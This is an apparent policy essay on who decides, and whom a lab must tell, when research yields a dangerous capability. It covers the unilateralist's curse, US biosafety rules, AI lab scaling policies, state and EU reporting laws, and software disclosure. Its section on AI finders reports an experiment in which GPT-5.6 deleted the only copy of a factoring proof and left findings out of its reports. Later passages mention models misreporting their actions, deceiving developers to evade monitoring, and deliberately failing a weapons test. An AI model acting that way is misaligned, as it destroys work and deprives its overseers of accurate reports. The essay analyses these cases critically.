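The researcher who finds a dangerous capability can bypass everyone else by posting a file or mentioning the result at a conference. Firing the researcher afterwards won't get the information back. A lab that wants researchers to wait for its decision therefore has to decide quickly.

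The head of a project can stop a whole team, but may have spent years raising money for the work. A review committee has less at stake, though it may take a narrow view of its job, as both mousepox committees did.

Company leaders can enforce even an expensive decision. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model had become worse at telling users the truth about what it had done and at asking permission before acting. This is encouraging, but a model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, so OpenAI gave up less than it would have by withholding a model whose only problem was that it was too good at hacking.

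Anthropic seems to have made a bigger sacrifice on 30 November 2026, when, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. But company executives can reverse such a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A legal requirement would still apply if the next chief executive were less willing to hold models back.

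An outside panel may judge a hazard best, but it takes time to assemble and means more people could leak the result. Consulting one or two specialists, as the mousepox team did, is quicker, but the quality of the advice depends on whom the finder thinks to ask.

A government can overrule a company, as the United States did when it asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*). But a government is also the decision-maker most likely to want to use the result as a weapon.

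A company could reasonably let its leadership decide but require a named outsider to agree before anyone does something irreversible. The outsider could be a single expert with security clearance who has agreed in advance to be consulted. This person should not be able to block a private warning to defenders, because an overcautious veto could leave people exposed.

### The unilateralist's curse

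The number of people who can act alone matters even if all of them are careful and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

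Suppose that releasing a result would do more harm than good, and that N finders judge the matter independently. Each has a probability p of wrongly choosing to release it. The chance that any one of them holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one releases the result is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1, the chance is 10% for a single finder, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The chance rises because the most optimistic finder in effect decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to include someone whose optimism is further from the truth, even though its members are no more reckless than the lone finder.

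Bostrom and colleagues calculate p, the chance that any one person acts, from how harmful the release would be and how much people's estimates of its value vary. If the harm is the same size as a typical error in those estimates (one standard deviation), p is about 16%. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is then about 50%.

A lab can lower the risk by improving people's judgment or by reducing the number who can act. If ten people can act and each has a 10% error rate, halving the error rate lowers the chance of release from 65% to 40%, and halving the number of people lowers it to 41%. Reducing the number is usually easier, since most labs can restrict who can open a file but few can halve their staff's error rate in a week.

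The formula probably overstates the risk within one team, because colleagues talk to one another and read the same papers, so their mistakes overlap. It fits separate labs better. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom et al. say this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

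The curse also applies to destroying a result. If any one of ten people can delete the only copy of a result that defenders need, the most pessimistic of them decides whether to keep it.

### Remedies for the curse, and the case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may settle any disagreement. But researchers who make the same discovery in separate labs may not know about each other, and they may disagree about whether to share the details of a dangerous result.

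Finders who cannot talk to each other can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. A careful bidder at an auction offers less than their own estimate of an item's value, because the winner is often whoever overestimated it most. A finder who wants to publish may have overestimated the benefit in the same way, and can ask what it would mean if everyone else with the same result had chosen to stay silent. In one worked example, a lone finder should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two possible actors, the estimate should exceed 0.54 standard deviations, and with four it should exceed 1. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions rarely come with such numbers, but finders can still require a larger estimated benefit when more people could act.

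People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to act to a law, a vote or an agreed person. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this policy as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because tall people are no more likely than others to be the optimists. In a more practical example, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines material from different sources), then resumed it under guidelines drawn up the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California. A finder who can't organise a vote can try to predict its result.

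Deference can also suppress a warning that people need. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. If he had imagined a vote on the leak among the officials with access to the papers, he would presumably have lost and kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends acting alone more generally and adds that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting.

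Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who were right than those who were wrong. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include people outside the group, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Finally, acting alone may have helped in the past by counteracting scholars' excessive deference. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so there may now be less deference to counteract.

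The point about modern science is convincing for a university researcher with a startling result. It is weaker for a company employee, whose salary and shares are reasons to stay quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept that more deference would make things worse in a group that already leans towards silence. Widening the vote makes it a little too easy for finders to get the result they want, because if they can choose the voters, they can usually find a majority.

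Deciding separately whether to warn and whether to publish would answer much of the objection. Someone who finds a software flaw and is overruled on publishing it can still privately tell the program's maintainers. Ellsberg had no such option, because he wanted to inform the public. The private recipient must also be someone who will protect people, which rules out an army like the one that received the tabun sample.

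### What US policy requires when biological research turns dangerous

The United States has changed its policy on dual-use biology twice since 2024. The 2024 policy covered "dual use research of concern" and pathogens made more capable of causing a pandemic. It relied on lists to identify work that needed oversight and did not govern research without federal funding.

In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to replace that policy and suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* quotes the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers work on an infectious agent or toxin that involves "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The order also directed the White House science office to develop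 a strategy for privately funded work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued notices in May and June 2025 to carry out the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The US government's replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by results instead of by a list of organisms. The definition covers work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful and making a vaccine less effective. Because work that "achieves" an outcome counts even if the researchers didn't seek it, the definition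 covers accidental results.

The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, has to watch for such outcomes throughout the work. What happens next depends on how serious the result looks:

- **The work could potentially produce a listed outcome, and nobody has reviewed it for that risk.** The investigator halts it, carries out an initial analysis of risks and benefits with the institution's review committee, and informs the funding agency.
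- **The work may already meet the full definition.** The investigator halts it immediately and has 24 hours to notify the committee, the institution's designated contact and the funding agency.

The committee needs at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflicts of interest. A separate national body reviews proposals for potentially dangerous work. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if the case is urgent. The funding agency then decides whether to pay for the work.

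If the mousepox experiment had taken place in the United States today with federal money, the plan might still have passed under these rules, because a project does not count as potentially dangerous if experts would consider the bad outcome "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The mousepox team had described the prospect of a lethal virus in similar terms. But once ten resistant mice had died, the investigators would have had to stop and report within a day instead of going straight on to the vaccine test.

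The policy also gives investigators a reason not to look too closely. Reporting the work could end the project, since the government won't fund work that meets the definition. If they fail to recognise and report such work, they and their institution can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The penalty is severe, but it only deters people who expect to be caught. The rules also leave open what should happen to a dangerous virus that remains after the work stops.

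The ban mostly does not cover computer-only work. Researchers may build biological design software and use it to design new agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make or modify an agent designed this way. A biological version of the MegaSyn run would therefore not trigger the 24-hour report, even if it produced thousands of designs. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

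The policy also leaves a gap around private funding. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must report potentially dangerous work that others fund, but only once a year. The policy merely encourages institutions with no federal money to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

In December 2026 the new system was still being set up. The national review body was due by mid-October and guidance for institutions by mid-November. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees, and the 2025 suspension lasts until the agencies' guidance and the new reviews are in place. Infectious disease and biosafety experts told Infection Control Today, in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.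 This is a reasonable worry about the ban but a weaker objection to the 24-hour rule, which would be useful even if the government funded more of this research.

### What AI companies' own policies provide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company determines between reports that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This version of the policy took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

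That 30-day deadline applies only to risks from a model's misaligned behaviour or from automated research. If an internal model proved unexpectedly good at designing poisons, that ability would not require Anthropic to publish an extra analysis until it released the model. None of the policy's four capability thresholds specifically covers hacking, the skill that made Claude Mythos Preview so alarming. Anthropic covers some legal duties in separate documents, so this policy is not its only safeguard.

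The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or release a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and at least one person who can receive these reports is an executive outside the officer's chain of command.

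Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment and lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its analysis. Such changes are a good reason to run that review whenever a model surprises its developers, not only at planned points.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy made a stronger commitment than the current one. It required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers stop by themselves, careless ones will set the pace. That may be right, but it also gives executives a respectable reason to continue whenever a rival is close behind.

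OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. In the first hour after an unexpected discovery, the company's August 2026 rule on pausing after serious alerts probably matters more than this process.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests that should prompt a response before a model reaches a critical level of capability. Internal governance bodies then decide whether the safety case is good enough for release. Anthropic sometimes asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports, but none of the three companies' frameworks gives outsiders a vote.

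### When an AI model is the finder

An AI research agent may discover something dangerous while nobody is watching. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, tested what several models would do in that situation. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had already made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. It had to send a progress report to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that these reports often leaked to the military.

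Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones from mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers used eight main findings in each field, five of them dual-use. One was a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. No prompt described a finding as dangerous or mentioned weapons, so the model had to recognise the hazard for itself.

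GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports when it knew the reports leaked to the military. In 57% of episodes, it deleted the result and did not report the finding. In one mathematics episode, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof and reported only the ordinary findings. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything, and they always reported it when they did.

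If both percentages describe the same episodes, GPT-5.6 left the finding out of its report but kept the file in about a third of them. This is much less worrying than deletion, since somebody could still find the file. A person might also stay silent in this scenario, where the only available message may reach an army and nobody else is likely to make the discovery. Leo Szilard kept his idea of the nuclear chain reaction out of circulation without destroying it. Kezin and colleagues recall that he worked it out in 1933 and filed a secret patent on it the next year.

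The experiment does not establish why GPT-5.6 behaved this way. The Center for AI Safety mentions concerns about the model deleting users' files in ordinary work, so a general tendency to delete files could be part of the explanation. But in the factoring episode it chose to delete the one file that could do great harm, which looks more like a judgment about danger. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, simeon_c (2026) proposes more generally that training a model to resist every attempt at misuse may make it behave erratically around anything close to a forbidden subject. GPT-5.6's deletions would fit that theory. If the theory is right, the other three models' restraint suggests that developers can avoid this side effect.

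The best argument for letting an AI system decide alone is that it may have to act before anyone can answer, or may have good evidence that the person it reports to is dangerous. But a model in a sealed environment has little information about who else has the result, which defenders could use it, or whether what it has been told is true. If it wrongly deleted the result, it could destroy the warning someone needed to replace a vulnerable form of encryption, and the lab would not learn that its models could make such discoveries.

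Relying on each copy of a model to stay silent would not even keep a discovery secret reliably. Suppose ten runs of GPT-5.6 made the same discovery and each had an independent 93% chance of leaving it out of its report. The chance of at least one report mentioning it would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. Most of the runs could therefore withhold the discovery from the lab, and it could still leak. Unlike human colleagues, the runs might have no way to consult one another.

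An AI model should be free to stop its own work and to keep hazardous details out of a report that might leak. It should not destroy the only copy of its result, publish it or hide from its developers that it has withheld something. Even a short note that a factoring result was withheld could show an army where to look, so the model needs a private way to reach a responsible person at the lab.

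## Whom the law requires a lab to tell

As of December 2026, most labs have no legal duty to tell a government about a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone. The clearest exception is federally funded biology in the United States, where the July 2026 policy gives investigators 24 hours to report. Lawmakers built the main AI laws around incidents, so a company must report a catastrophe but often does not have to report a capability that would make one possible.

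### What California, New York and Illinois count as an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

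Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

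Only the last of these can happen without harming anybody. Discovering that a model gives excellent advice on nerve agents fits none of the four, provided the model didn't deceive its developer. Even if a thief copied that model's weights, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until somebody got hurt.

The legislature seems to have wanted more than this. In the findings at the start of the act, it wrote that incident reporting helps the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But findings don't create duties, and although a court might use them to interpret an unclear phrase, "results in death or bodily injury" is clear.

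"Catastrophic risk" is also narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways. Expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon is one of them. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal closely directs the model may fall outside the definition. The law also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, which is a rough test of uplift.

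New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

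Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a 72-hour deadline too, but the developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. According to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer complies with its safety framework, so an auditor might notice an unreported discovery.

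A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million in California for failing to report. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large ones. A large developer could easily afford the fine, so a public lawsuit by the attorney general is probably the stronger deterrent.

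New York could close the main gap without a new law. Its office may adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use that power to ask labs to report severe capabilities before anyone is hurt.

### How a state might still hear of a harmless discovery

Large developers must also send each of the three states a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries are normally due every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

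These summaries cover risks that have not yet caused harm, so they come closest to what a finder of a dangerous capability would need to report. But three months is a long time to wait, and the words "internal use" exclude many risks. A model that evades its monitors while writing the company's code clearly creates such a risk, but one that could help a stranger make a poison is dangerous mainly if somebody releases or steals it. A cautious developer would report both, but a reluctant one would have a respectable legal argument for omitting the second.

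California law may protect an employee who reports a dangerous capability even when the company has no duty to report it. The state protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, even if nobody has been harmed. But this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a chemist on another team who discovers the capability may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report legal violations, but a company that stays silent about a discovery that has harmed nobody may not have committed one.

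All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can stay silent about its model's ability to design poisons, but it can't tell a journalist that none of its models has that ability. If it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, though it may redact details to protect public safety. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model it keeps internal.

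### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, reproduced in part in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists incidents and malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the act's introductory text, likewise refers to a model whose development or use "causes a serious incident".

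Article 52 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, even if nothing has gone wrong. This notice concerns the model's general capabilities, so a provider that has already sent one does not seem to have to send another when it discovers that the same model can design toxins.

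A code of practice fills in the details. The code is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. The Commission has had power to enforce the act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories the following deadlines for an initial report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

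- Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then update the report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If someone stole a copy of a model's weights and no one was hurt, the company would have to report the theft within five days under the European code but would not have to file an incident report in California.

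Of these texts, the code also comes closest to requiring a lab to report a harmless discovery. Before selling a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been seriously undermined. Examples include near misses, a material change in the model's capabilities, and signs that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The last example matters most for an accidental discovery, because the model may have had the capability all along. The signatory must finish the update within a "reasonable" time and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of finishing.

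This duty covers models that are already on the market, but many surprising skills turn up earlier. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It also excludes models that exist only for scientific research. It is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that employees use in their everyday work, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

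Pistillo argues that such use probably does bring a model under the act, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". The research exception would still apply if the company developed and used the model solely for scientific research. This reading is sensible, but it means that whether the act applies depends on where employees work and what they use the model for. A developer might have no duties under the act while its engineers in San Francisco test a model, then come under it when its Dublin office starts using the model to write contracts.

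| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Does a harmless discovery count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Only if the model deceived its developer; otherwise perhaps in a quarterly summary |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | As in California |
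| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay | No, apart from the notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk level |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, through an updated Model Report, if the model is on the market |

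### The Chemical Weapons Convention and a molecule nobody has made

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Article II covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, farming, industry, research and protection against poisons. A laboratory can therefore hold a small amount of sarin to test antidotes without possessing a chemical weapon, but a new poison made to hurt people is a chemical weapon even if it appears on no list.

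The treaty's lists serve a different function. They identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a lab does not have to declare a molecule that exists only as a computed structure, even if it falls within one of the treaty's lists. The treaty defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", which a computer file does not have. The duties to declare depend on what a plant makes or handles, and often on how much. A plant making an unlisted organic chemical that contains phosphorus, as the classic nerve agents do, has to declare it only if it produces more than 30 tonnes a year. Negotiators designed that threshold to find factories that could switch to making weapons, and a drug-design company will not produce anywhere near that much.

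The purpose test can still apply to work done only on a computer. The treaty forbids countries to "develop" chemical weapons as well as to make them, and requires them to impose the same ban on people and companies through criminal law. Somebody who designs molecules in order to build a weapon may already be breaking that law. The MegaSyn team clearly had a different purpose, and it did well to keep the email that started the work, because a written record of the aim would be strong evidence if anyone questioned it.

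The Chemical Weapons Convention also doesn't designate anyone to receive reports from a private finder. Companies send their declarations to their own government, which passes them on to the OPCW in The Hague. A chemist can write to the government or the OPCW, but the treaty gives neither a standard procedure for receiving an alarming file from someone who hasn't made any of the chemicals it describes.

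### Laws that can stop a finder from telling people

Some laws restrict whom a finder may tell. US export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled information to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. The Commerce Department controls information for making many dual-use items, while the State Department's stricter munitions rules cover nerve agents.

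Export rules could apply when a careful lab seeks advice abroad. If the details that the MegaSyn team left out of its paper had counted as controlled technical information, the company would have needed a licence to send them to the Swiss laboratory that reviewed the text. Whether a bare list of predicted structures counts is uncertain, because the munitions rules cover information needed to design or produce a weapon, and a structure doesn't include instructions for making it. Before sending a file abroad, a lab should ask an export lawyer, who can usually answer from a general description.

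The Commerce Department's rules generally don't cover published information or fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, so a university group can discuss ordinary results freely with its foreign students. If the group decides that a result is too dangerous to publish, it may lose this exemption and need a licence to continue the discussion. The rules may therefore discourage caution, because they may restrict a researcher who withholds a dangerous result more than one who posts everything online.

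A lab that applies for a patent also risks a secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence or other designated agency believes that publication would harm national security. The order can bind a private inventor who has never worked for the government. It lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. The law allows inventors under an order to claim compensation, but those who break it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. The German authorities similarly imposed secrecy on Schrader's patent applications.

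An order of this kind can also stop the inventor from warning defenders without permission. The patent office can only act on an application it has seen, so a finder should decide who needs a warning before filing an application. Someone who made an invention in the United States also needs a licence to file for a patent abroad, unless six months have passed since they filed in the United States.

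None of these rules requires a lab to report a discovery. But a lab that applies for an export licence has to describe what it wants to send, so it informs the government anyway.

### What the US government did in June 2026

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice.

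A developer with bad news about its own model can now estimate how much the news might hurt the company. Anthropic lost its two best products for 19 days. A company that expects the same treatment has reason to describe a model's new skill vaguely, delay the test that would confirm it, or discuss it only with lawyers. It can't avoid that treatment by reporting to a state, because California and Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government and New York may pass them to other agencies.

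The June actions also give companies a reason to report early. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is much more disruptive than delaying its release, so a developer that expects the government to find out about a danger eventually would rather argue with officials before launch. Employees who know about the danger make it more likely that the government will find out, and officials would probably treat a concealed danger more harshly than a reported one.

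Which of these incentives is stronger depends largely on whether a company can predict what officials will do, and at the moment it mostly can't. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release information on how its AI testing framework works. A company might accept a known 30-day delay as a consequence of reporting, but an open-ended delay is much harder to accept. The government could improve matters with little effort by publishing its grounds for restricting a model and promising that a prompt report will count in a company's favour.

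The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The Commission's assurance would do little for a developer whose main fear is losing the right to sell its model.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, Congress was considering three major proposals for regulating frontier AI as of 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

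### A ten-person drug-design company

Suppose a ten-person company in Massachusetts runs its drug-design model overnight in December 2026 and gets thousands of predicted nerve agents, much as the MegaSyn team did, but nobody has made any of them.

The state AI laws don't apply, because the company's model isn't general-purpose (it only designs molecules) and took far less than 10^26 operations to train. California's reporting system accepts reports from members of the public, but only about critical safety incidents involving frontier models. The EU's duties for general-purpose models don't apply either. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires no declaration, because the company has a file but no chemical. The 24-hour rule in US biology policy doesn't cover chemicals.

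A contract may still require the company to report what it found. If a federal agency or a large drug company pays for the work, the agreement may require the company to notify the funder of certain results or let the funder review publications. Somebody should read those agreements in the first week. Insurance policies are also worth checking, since they may require notice too.

Otherwise, the law mainly limits what the company can do. The company must not help anyone turn the molecules into a weapon. It may need a licence before sending the file to a foreign expert or showing it to an employee who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. If it applies to patent any of the molecules, it could receive a secrecy order.

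The founder may still want to tell the government, but no federal office is legally responsible for receiving a list of predicted poisons. The best place to start is probably the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at an FBI field office; every field office has one. These coordinators mostly deal with threats, suspicious purchases and incidents, so the founder may have to explain why drawings of molecules matter. The founder should describe the result but keep the file, as Ekins did when the White House asked for his data. A voluntary clearinghouse might serve the company better, but no law requires anyone to use one.

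### A frontier developer with an unreleased model

Now suppose a large developer in San Francisco tests an unreleased model in the same month. The model gives expert-level help with making a chemical weapon, which none of the company's earlier models could do. It has not leaked or harmed anyone, and it did not try to hide the skill.

California does not require an incident report. The developer must consider the result when it prepares its next quarterly summary, but that could be almost three months away, and the developer can argue that a skill useful mainly to outsiders is not a risk from internal use. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a framework that promises to notify a government when a model crosses a certain threshold may create a more immediate duty.

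If the model had instead deliberately failed the weapons test to get around the company's controls, this could count as a critical safety incident even though nobody was hurt. The exception for tests applies only to those designed to provoke deception, and a chemistry test is not one. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident in California. If it happened in January 2027, the developer would have 72 hours in New York and Illinois, provided those states' laws covered the model.

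In Europe, the AI Act does not cover pre-release testing. The developer should still check whether its released models have the same skill, perhaps in a weaker form that earlier tests missed. If one does and the developer has signed the code of practice, it may have to update that model's report and give the AI Office access. Testing released models could therefore create a new duty, but that is a poor reason to skip the test, because customers are already using them.

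The company can offer the federal government access under the June framework, but that framework covers models on their way to release. If the company decides never to release the model, no one in the federal government has a clear legal right to be told about it. The company could approach the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June.

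## Warning those who can build defences

A government that learns of a dangerous result may be unable to fix anything. Only the people who maintain a program can repair it, and only a company that makes DNA can refuse an order for a toxin gene. Whoever finds the result has to warn them before an attacker learns of it, and without alerting the attacker. Software security has a standard way of doing this, which AI labs and biologists have begun to copy.

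### How software security does it

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program privately sends its maintainers enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the two sides agree on a publication date. The maintainers release a fix, users install it, and the finder then publishes the details.

According to Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, someone who finds a software flaw conventionally publishes it 90 days after discovery or, if a fix arrives sooner, about 45 days after the fix. Without a deadline, a company could ignore the flaw for years, leaving its customers exposed to anyone else who found it. The 45 days give users time to install the fix.

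AI has made those 45 days more dangerous. When a program's code is public, a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview has already turned recent Firefox fixes into working attacks. Waiting to explain the flaw may now leave users unaware of how urgent the update is, while a capable attacker works out the flaw from the fix.

If the maintainers don't answer, or the flaw affects many companies at once, the finder can go to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports to the affected companies and helps settle the timing of disclosure.

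### Hazards that nobody can patch

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. One of two students who rebuilt the model used the same comparison against OpenAI, pointing out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions about disclosure that depend on special features of software. Maintainers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users less.

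Other fields lack some or all of these features. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Learning how to enrich uranium brings a country closer to having a bomb but doesn't help it build better shelters against one.

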